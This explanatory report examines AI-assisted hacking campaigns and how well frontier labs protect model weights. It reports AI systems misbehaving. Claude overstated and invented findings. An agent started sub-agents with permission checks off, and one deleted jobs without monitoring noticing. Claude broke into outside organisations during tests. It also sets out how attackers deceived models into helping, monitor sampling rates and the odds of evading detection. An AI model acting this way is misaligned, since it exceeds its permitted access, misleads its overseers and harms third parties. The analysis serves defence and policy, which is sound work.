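The rest of the computing is probably affordable for a well-funded gang. OpenAI gave no figure, but suppose that each of the 700 agents read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million. At the prices Brucato gave for Claude 2 in 2024, that would cost

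700 × ($80 + $24) = $72,800

This is more than seven times the budget RAND assumes for an OC2 attacker but well within the $1 million for OC3. Even if the real use was ten times higher, the cost would still be within the OC3 budget. Criminals with stolen accounts could make someone else pay, although the provider's rate limits would slow hundreds of agents working at once.

The model itself is much harder to get. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model that led the attack, and it deactivated and encrypted the model after the breach. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has the safeguards that OpenAI switched off for the test. OpenAI and Anthropic allow some vetted customers to use more of their models' hacking skills, so an account with that permission would be worth far more to a reseller than an ordinary one. An attacker could also try to trick a public model into helping,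 but would have to keep deceiving it over thousands of actions while the provider monitored the account.

Open-weight models avoid this problem because whoever runs one can remove its safeguards, but in July they weren't good enough. The UK institute and Irregular estimated that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic models released four to seven months before it, according to Epoch AI. If the same gap applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, an open-weight model would match it between November 2026 and February 2027. Epoch AI cautions that the gap could be longer for the newest closed models, which may have broken the trend. Z.AI has since released the stronger GLM-5.3.

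That estimate is for the released model. The abstatisticalconsulting post argues that the attack did not require a large advance over what GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could already do, so keeping OpenAI's research model secret may not protect anyone for long.

An outside attacker would also have to stay hidden for longer. If they were stealing a large model's weights, copying the file out might by itself take much more time than OpenAI's agents had. Thousands of failed attempts would give a defender many chances to notice the attack. If each action had only a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, an attacker who took 17,600 actions would have about a 17% chance of going unnoticed.

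## Governments and criminals that attack with AI tools

Governments and criminals had been using AI models to break into networks for months before OpenAI's agents did it by accident. They mostly used models that anyone could rent or download, so their attacks better show what AI does for an ordinary attacker. AI companies need to know whether AI gives attackers the skill to break into their systems, which most attackers have lacked.

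### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code for espionage. It described the group that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

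The operators had built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. On its own, a job such as scanning a network looked like ordinary security work. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude ran mostly free programs that professional testers use, so the group itself mainly contributed the software that connected them.

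Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attack, when to use stolen credentials and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude searched a database for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on that task. People account for 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, less than the 10 to 20% Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign. The time people spent building and adjusting the framework may explain the difference.

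The reviews still mattered, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries. Somebody had to recognise these mistakes, and Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. So while the campaign is good evidence that AI multiplies a skilled team's output, it is weak evidence that AI can replace such a team.

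Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government had backed the campaign. No independent agency had confirmed the claim when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, and the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, asked how Anthropic had identified the group. Anthropic's report describes the attack in detail but doesn't explain the attribution.

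### The lone operators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described attacks the company had disrupted since the previous December. The clearest case of a lone operator is GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. The attacker tracked 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party members and donors. The attacker also built a search engine in which people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name.

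An attacker used Claude to help write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. AI agents also scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings. The attacker chose the targets and built a scanner that looked for exposed API keys. The month-long campaign used only stolen keys to access AI, so the keys' owners paid for that use.

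Anthropic doesn't name the attacker or explain how it knows that one person did all this, which would be hard to prove if the requests were spread over many stolen keys. But the company could see what the attacker asked Claude to do, so its description of the methods is probably more reliable than its claim that the attacker acted alone.

Other cases in the same report involved small groups. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude around the clock to search network equipment software for flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

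That result matters for the theft of model weights because RAND's experts rated crime syndicates only 2 out of 5 on having large numbers of zero-days. If small groups can now produce them at this rate, that score is too low. However, Anthropic calls most of these findings only "possible", and the group's members were not typical attackers. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

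Anthropic's report doesn't establish its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, or the stronger claim in the headline of Riley (2026), *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they can't show what a typical criminal achieves with Claude. People also directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. GTG-50029 ran a campaign that once would have needed a team, but it attacked political websites, which are much easier targets than the isolated networks that RAND considered as targets for states.

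Attackers still need some skill to be dangerous. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, the ability to organise AI agents and tools into one operation, now distinguished the dangerous attackers from the rest. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework for this, but other attackers can now download one.

### Artex

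A Chinese engineer released one such framework, Artex, in July 2026. It was free and meant for authorised security tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Artex has no built-in model, so the user connects one, and Artex's agents then look for weaknesses, exploit them and steal data. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and capable enough, and showed no noticeable safeguards when users described the attack as a test.

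Attackers were using Artex by August, within two months of its release. The method had taken longer to spread than the tool did. GTG-50029 was using PentAGI, an older public framework, roughly six to nine months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002. A state group may not have been the first to use the method, though, because Anthropic had already found a less automated case of hacking with Claude in June 2025.

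The engineer took Artex down on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid version kept circulating. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control pages open to the internet, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers.

Both criminals and state groups used Artex. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which used Artex, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Microsoft attributed attacks on hundreds of organisations to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Its victims included ConnectWise, which supplies software for managing other companies' computers. CrowdStrike reported attacks by another Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda.

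| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful |
| GTG-50029 | 42 | At least 14 |
| Storm-0940, against ConnectWise's customers | More than 2,250 | At least 162 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | At least 9 |

Different companies produced these counts, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise break-in gave access to 2,250 customers' systems, but Microsoft counted attempts to sign in to them, at a rate of 2,900 a minute, according to *Microsoft*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on the company's findings. The security company Huntress's 162 confirmed cases are about 7% of the 2,250. *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that most of Storm-0940's wider targeting also failed. A success rate of a few per cent is still enough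 for attackers when each attempt takes almost no effort.

### The breaches at US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex to breach several US agencies, including the CIA and FBI, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The affected CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information, and an official told the Associated Press that the intruders had reached nothing classified there. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* also names the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Agriculture Department. Investigators had not established whether the hackers took particularly sensitive information.

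The AI apparently flooded the targets with attempts to exploit known flaws that the agencies had not yet fixed, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. Published accounts contain almost nothing about what the hackers did themselves. They presumably chose the agencies and connected a model, but nobody outside the investigation can tell how closely they directed the agents.

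The attribution is the weakest of the three because it comes from unnamed officials. In its public warning about Artex in November, the FBI did not mention these breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft's findings on Storm-0940 don't show that the same group attacked the agencies, and because anyone can download the tool, its use is little evidence of who was behind the attacks. China denies involvement.

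Better evidence shows that somebody is using such tools against the US government. On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. It did not say how many incidents there were or name the agencies.

### Known flaws and stolen passwords

The same CISA alert gives good reason for scepticism. CISA wrote that these tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The tools only let attackers work faster and against more targets. FBI officials likewise stressed basic security and prompt updates in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*.

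The attackers in these cases mostly used familiar methods. Storm-0940 got in by trying common passwords on many accounts and by exploiting software exposed to the internet. ShinyHunters' affiliates usually began with stolen credentials. The WordPress flaw was new, but it came from a well-known kind of programming mistake. Anthropic says none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. Secure logins and up-to-date software would probably have stopped most of these attackers, whether or not they used AI.

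Attackers move quickly, which makes this advice harder to follow. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after the first infection. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down a production system can still take an hour.

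Roth also argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to automated scans. AI agents can now be used to study an ordinary company's forgotten websites and old code. If he is right, the tools affect the smaller suppliers and customers of leading AI developers more than the developers themselves, which skilled attackers already had reason to study.

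For now, attackers who use these tools also give up stealth for speed. That hardly matters to a criminal who steals customer records and leaves within hours, but it is a serious handicap for anyone who needs days or months to copy a large model's weights. The handicap may not last, since Anthropic also caught a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The company says its attribution fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.

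### The campaign against AI companies

Only one of these campaigns clearly set out to attack AI companies. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys for several providers' models, and used the keys for further attacks. Over about four days, it tried similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies.

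The actor's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes. Anthropic says they all failed and that the actor never got into the company's own systems. Anthropic is judging its own security, and it doesn't say how many of the thirty other companies lost anything. Still, the case fits Roth's argument. With AI, one criminal operation could repeat a successful attack across much of an industry within days, though it apparently failed to breach the developer at the centre of that industry.

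GTG-1002's targets included technology companies, but Anthropic doesn't name them or say whether any of them developed AI. GTG-50029 targeted political organisations, and the hackers in the New York Times report targeted government agencies.

Several attackers stole AI keys even though they weren't targeting AI companies. Amazon's decoy systems also recorded Artex agents collecting credentials for AI models between 3 October and 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the stolen keys covered the cost of the models that searched for more keys. Reselling stolen access already took little skill, and agents now reduce the labour involved.

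AI tools have therefore made it easier to attack the customers and suppliers around a leading developer. None of these cases shows an ordinary attacker using AI tools to reach a closed model's weights. OpenAI's own agents got much further into a company that runs AI infrastructure, but they used a research model that outsiders couldn't access.

### How far open-weight models trail

How long attackers have to wait for a model that good depends partly on open-weight developers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay. It tested two leading open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for older closed models that had performed about as well. The delay is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's release.

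The main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

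AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber work. The headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far V4-Pro lags behind the best closed models on long attacks.

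AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, so no model loses points for setting off an alarm. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't try to maximize their performance.

The institute warns that its results apply only to cyber skills and do not imply a similar lag in other abilities. The results also do not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The institute's earlier tests put the lag at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A later British and American test of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's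 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Restricting access to a model can keep a capability from attackers only until an equally skilled open-weight model is available. If the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos Preview, restricting access from April would have kept its abilities from the public until between August and November 2026. The period may be longer, given Kimi K3's results. It would be shorter if someone stole the weights or got into an approved user's account.

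Attackers often don't need to wait for a better tool, because price can matter more than skill when a tool makes thousands of attempts. One long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Restrictions on the strongest models

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and American developers have tried to use it that way. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities, Axios reported in September 2026.

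Such a programme depends on the security of everyone who has access, and Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and programmes for trusted users. It said in its September report that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, a related model. One distillation case involved a model of that class, but Anthropic didn't say in its summary whether the model was restricted. GTG-50020 tried to reach the unreleased Claude model and failed. These findings are reassuring, but they cover only the period up to August 2026 and only misuse that Anthropic detected.

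Chinese developers have also begun to restrict what they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. If other open-weight developers follow, their models could fall further behind in cyber skills even as they improve in other areas.

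Developers can reduce these skills by removing material about attacks from the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good balance of cost and effectiveness but says no current method removes the risk completely. Users can also try to train the missing skills back into an open-weight model.

In late 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Language models that the ministry considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking groups in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

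An export ban would do little to stop attackers inside China, who wouldn't need to import anything. It also wouldn't remove the copies of models that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

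## How closed laboratory infrastructure changes the threat

Restricting who may use a model achieves little if someone can steal its weights. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet defend their models' weights against a capable state. It put both companies at or just below SL3, RAND's level for protection against crime syndicates. Daily Sabah attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it.

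Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, said on the record that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She thought even that level was far too low to protect against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the work needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

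Neither article names the people who assessed the companies. RAND wrote the scale but did not necessarily inspect any company, and a company's level depends on details that few outsiders see.

The Financial Times report came two days after the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement by American officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A state that stole these discoveries could in theory read a great deal of secret Western data, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the report. A mathematical discovery may fit on a few pages, so the companies would have to guard it like an algorithmic insight rather than like terabytes of weights.

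### Anthropic's account of its own defences

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the 186-page report on the security blog rud.is, explains that the company designed its protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

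This is close to SL3, but RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders as well as crime syndicates. A company that leaves out the more sophisticated insiders could fall a little short of SL3, which may be what Rosen meant by "not even fully". Anthropic's admission therefore supports the rating of Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because a company can't know its rival's defences in detail.

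The report lists ten controls on access to the weights. The table groups them by the step of a theft that they make harder.

| What the thief has to do | Controls that get in the way |
|---|---|
| Log in as someone with access | Hardware security keys; checks on the device; a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved locations |
| Run programs and move around the network | Servers that run only approved programs; a network divided into segments |
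| Read or copy the weights | Approval by two people; limits on cloud storage locations |
| Send the copy out | Limits on outgoing bandwidth |
| Stay unnoticed | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted the caveats in the public version, without showing which six had them. Readers can tell that the company has thought about every step of a theft, but not where a thief would be most likely to succeed.

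Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder. As it rents processors from more providers, whose security is uneven, it has more places to defend. It thinks better models will help attackers faster than they help defenders. Its other defences may also make the weights a more attractive target, because stricter checks on customers and measures against distillation make it harder to get what one wants from the model without stealing it. This is probably true for states and rival developers, who could run a stolen model, but a criminal who resells stolen access is more likely to look for another key.

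### What closure takes from an attacker

Smeets counted a place to test attacks among the things a serious attacker needs. Ray is free, so someone who wants to break into a Ray cluster can install it at home in an afternoon and experiment until something works, without the cluster's owner seeing any of it. But nobody outside Anthropic has a working copy of the system that holds Claude's weights, so an attacker has to learn about it on the live system, where any mistake may set off an alarm.

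Practicing on a private copy can greatly improve an attacker's chance of going unnoticed. Suppose again that each action has a one in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm. An attacker who takes 17,600 actions, about as many as OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face, has a 17% chance of going unnoticed. If the attacker could take nine out of ten of those actions on a private copy, they would take only 1,760 on the real system, and the chance would rise to 84%.

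Attackers also can't search code they don't have. This matters more now that AI models can read code around the clock, as they did for the Chinese-speaking group that looked for flaws in network equipment. But closed laboratories build partly on open software such as Ray, which Anyscale says OpenAI uses. An attacker who guesses which open software a laboratory uses can practise on it. The laboratory's own code and the way the parts fit together stay hidden, though a former employee may remember a good deal of this.

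The weights also exist in fewer places. Lumelsky and Elbaz used a public search engine to count more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, and each server's owner had to protect it alone. A closed developer knows where its weights are and can concentrate its defences there, though a popular model may still run on thousands of servers in several companies' data centres.

Finally, a single security team can watch all of those places, at least in principle. In practice, Anthropic falls short of this, by its own account. Besides the security monitoring in the table, the company uses AI models to look for misbehaviour in its internal AI traffic. According to rud.is, these monitors read all of some kinds of traffic, a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal requests that involve tools. If someone misused an internal account for 100 such requests, there would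 be about an 18% chance that the monitor read at least one of them. The system passes about 50 suspicious cases a week to human reviewers.

In one incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Monitoring did not detect this, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. A thief who copied files would leave nothing missing to reveal the theft. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

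### What closure adds

A closed laboratory keeps everything an attacker wants in one organisation. RAND's upper figure for an OC4 operation is $10 million, which would be cheap for the weights of a leading model, though no state would spend that much on one of the 230,000 exposed Ray servers. A top cyber power can mount more than a hundred such operations a year, so it could target each leading laboratory several times and still have most of its capacity left.

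Fewer outsiders look for flaws in a closed system. Bishop Fox could find the missing login in Ray because anyone can study Ray. Wiz and Oligo found flaws in inference servers, and there are no reports that criminals had used those flaws first. Xint could find the flaw in OpenAI's compaction feature because customers use that feature. Customers never interact with the systems that store weights, so only people the laboratory invites can test those systems.

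In February and March 2026, an employee of METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. The METR employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This system doesn't guard the model weights, but one outsider found problems in three weeks that Anthropic's own staff had missed, so more probably remain.

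A closed laboratory also depends on suppliers whose mistakes it may not notice. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a platform for collecting training data to get an API key. For about two weeks they had access to models including the restricted Mythos Preview. This seems to be the unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" that Anthropic confirmed in The Week's *AI arms race*. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not get any weights.

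Anthropic's human feedback suppliers employ roughly 50,000 people to judge and test its models, and only the suppliers vet these workers. Few if any of them need access to weights, but they outnumber the people a laboratory would normally consider insiders, and each has an account that an attacker could steal.

Another supplier, Irregular, ran hacking tests for Anthropic in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and it broke into three outside organisations. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI models hack into 3 outside groups during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these cases and promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on". The earliest attack dated from April, but Anthropic discovered it only in late July, according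 to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had just admitted to a similar problem.

Cloud providers are the hardest suppliers to do without because they own many of the machines on which closed models run. Until confidential computing works well for large models, a developer has to trust the provider's administrators as well as its own. Some of the provider's other customers may also be attackers who rent machines in the same data centres.

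### Open-weight developers and their users

Publishing the weights removes the most valuable target, but much of the risk then moves to the people who run the model.

| Risk | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a released model's weights | The theft with the most to gain | Nothing left to steal |
| Theft of an unreleased model | Serious | Serious until release, and afterwards for any version it keeps back |
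| Badly protected servers | Mostly the developer's and its cloud partners' problem | Every user's own problem |
| A flaw in serving software | A few companies update their servers | Every user has to hear about it and install the fix |
| Tampered copies | Customers never receive a copy | A user may download one by mistake |
| Misuse of the model | The developer can watch requests | Nobody can watch them all |

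The second row has become more important as Chinese developers withhold more. If Tencent still has the version of Hy4 from before it reduced the model's cyber functions, that is the version a thief would want, and Tencent has to guard it much as Anthropic guards Mythos.

Users of open-weight models are hard to find, which makes them hard to warn. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee worries mainly about dependence on China and compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. But its finding also helps explain why fixes for AI software spread so slowly. A closed developer can update its own servers without asking anyone, while many users who run their own copies, like the federal agencies with Ray, first have to find them.

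A company that only wants to use a model safely may find a closed model easier, since it has to protect API keys instead of servers. But criminals want those keys, and if the company runs an open-weight model on a well-protected server, it has no account with a developer that criminals could abuse.

### Whether secrecy helps

According to rud.is, Anthropic described the simple ways to disable its monitoring only in the unredacted version of the August report, to keep them out of search engines and models' training data. This is a sensible precaution, particularly against Anthropic's own models, which could otherwise learn how to avoid the monitors. A published list of weak controls would also save an outside attacker months of work.

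The drawback of closed infrastructure is that outsiders have to take the company's word. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) welcomes how much Anthropic disclosed voluntarily, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot test that presumption, nor can they confirm or refute the Financial Times rating.

A company can also mislead the public without meaning to. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback suppliers, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic had rated the relevant risk before it noticed the gap, and it had to revise the rating afterwards. It reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But since a company can be wrong about its own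 safeguards for eleven months, somebody has to check its public statements even when they are honest.

Members of Congress have had limited success getting information from Anthropic. In August, a group led by Representative Casar asked the company about its three accidental attacks and complained that it had not released the relevant logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic answered some of their questions, but in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, the members listed others that they thought it had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. They also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

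Counts of attacks are the weakest part of the evidence. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them" and that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is. The same uncertainty applies to thefts of model weights.

Separating the kinds of information resolves much of the dispute. An attacker gains a lot from knowing which of ten controls has a weakness, but very little from knowing how many attempted break-ins a laboratory detected last year. Even that number could help a state that had made five attempts, because if it read that the laboratory had caught three, it would learn that two had gone unnoticed. The laboratory could avoid this by publishing rounded figures after a delay, or by giving exact figures only to the government.

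Outsiders can also check confidential details without publishing them. METR already reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research, not the security of the weights. According to Daily Sabah, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on the day of the Financial Times report that independent evaluators should have access to developers' internal systems to assess their models and safety measures. If that access included the controls on weights, an evaluator could say whether the six hidden caveats are serious without revealing them.

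### Khanna's letters

Ro Khanna represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. On 30 September 2026, he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for a description of their defences, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

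Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole an advanced model's weights. Copying terabytes unnoticed takes much longer than a click, but he is right that one theft could undo years of work. He also wrote that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered Reuters' request for comment. A member of the minority party normally can't force a company to reply, so the letters rely mainly on publicity. Casar's experience suggests that a company may answer the easier questions and skip the most important ones. The letters did at least ask about attempted thefts as well as successful ones, and information about attempts would be far more useful while nobody has confirmed a theft.

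### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3 after its own scale of AI Safety Levels. SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following those unilaterally.

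The policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" in two situations. The first is when a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For this case, Anthropic's own plan is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second is when AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically sped up AI progress as a whole. For this case, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which does not commit it to reaching any particular level of security. It also promises to keep complete records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for threats from employees and from the models themselves.

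Anthropic explains this as a problem of collective action. If one developer paused to improve its security while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose influence. Anthropic has therefore promised to follow some of the stricter recommendations if it is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. It adds in the policy that developers who accept a credible common safety regime would not need to treat one another as potential thieves. Such a regime would help an American laboratory only if the states most likely to attack it also joined.

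Even the recommended level, SL4, may be too low for its stated purpose. For automated research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the leading states, could do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. But RAND designed SL4 to withstand a state's standard operations. A model that could replace a whole laboratory's researchers would surely be a top-priority target for states, and protecting it calls for SL5.

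### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

To reach the higher levels, the laboratories would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains much more tightly and give fewer employees access to the weights. According to UDN, Rosen thinks this would slow development and have a real economic cost.

Isolating a laboratory's network would slow its researchers first, because they couldn't install the latest version of a package from the internet. Someone would have to inspect each package and carry it in, but this restriction would have kept out most of the malware that LiteLLM users installed in March. Supply-chain controls also cause delays, because a laboratory that buys hardware and software only from suppliers it has investigated will often have to wait for things its competitors can order immediately.

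Restrictions on staff take up time every day. Suppose 200 researchers each need a sensitive file five times a day, and a colleague spends five minutes approving each request. The approvals would take 83 hours a day, the full working time of about ten people, and the researchers would also have to wait for them. A company can reduce this work by giving fewer people access, but then fewer people can improve the model.

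Anthropic has accepted delays for security before. After the accidental attacks, it stopped its cyber tests until it had moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation. It also paused higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These measures were meant to contain the models rather than prevent theft, but they show that a leading laboratory can stop part of its work for weeks and then resume. The delay from SL4 would be smaller but permanent.

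A rough calculation shows why a company might still refuse. AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. Suppose that a thief is equally far behind overall, and that SL4 would slow a laboratory by a tenth, or 1.2 months in every year. If the laboratory cares only about its lead, the slowdown is worthwhile only if

reduction in the yearly chance of theft × 4 to 7 months > 1.2 months

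so SL4 would have to reduce that chance by at least 17 to 30 percentage points. A laboratory that thinks the chance of theft is 5% a year would stay where it is. The result depends on a guess about the slowdown, but a company would need to be very worried about theft, or find a much cheaper way to reach SL4, for the answer to change.

### Requirements and government help

That calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a hostile state or criminal group used stolen weights to attack hospitals or build weapons, the laboratory would bear only a small part of the damage. This is the best argument for a legal requirement, and it holds even if laboratories are careful. A requirement would also deal with Anthropic's collective action problem, at least within one country, because no competitor could gain by skipping the expense.

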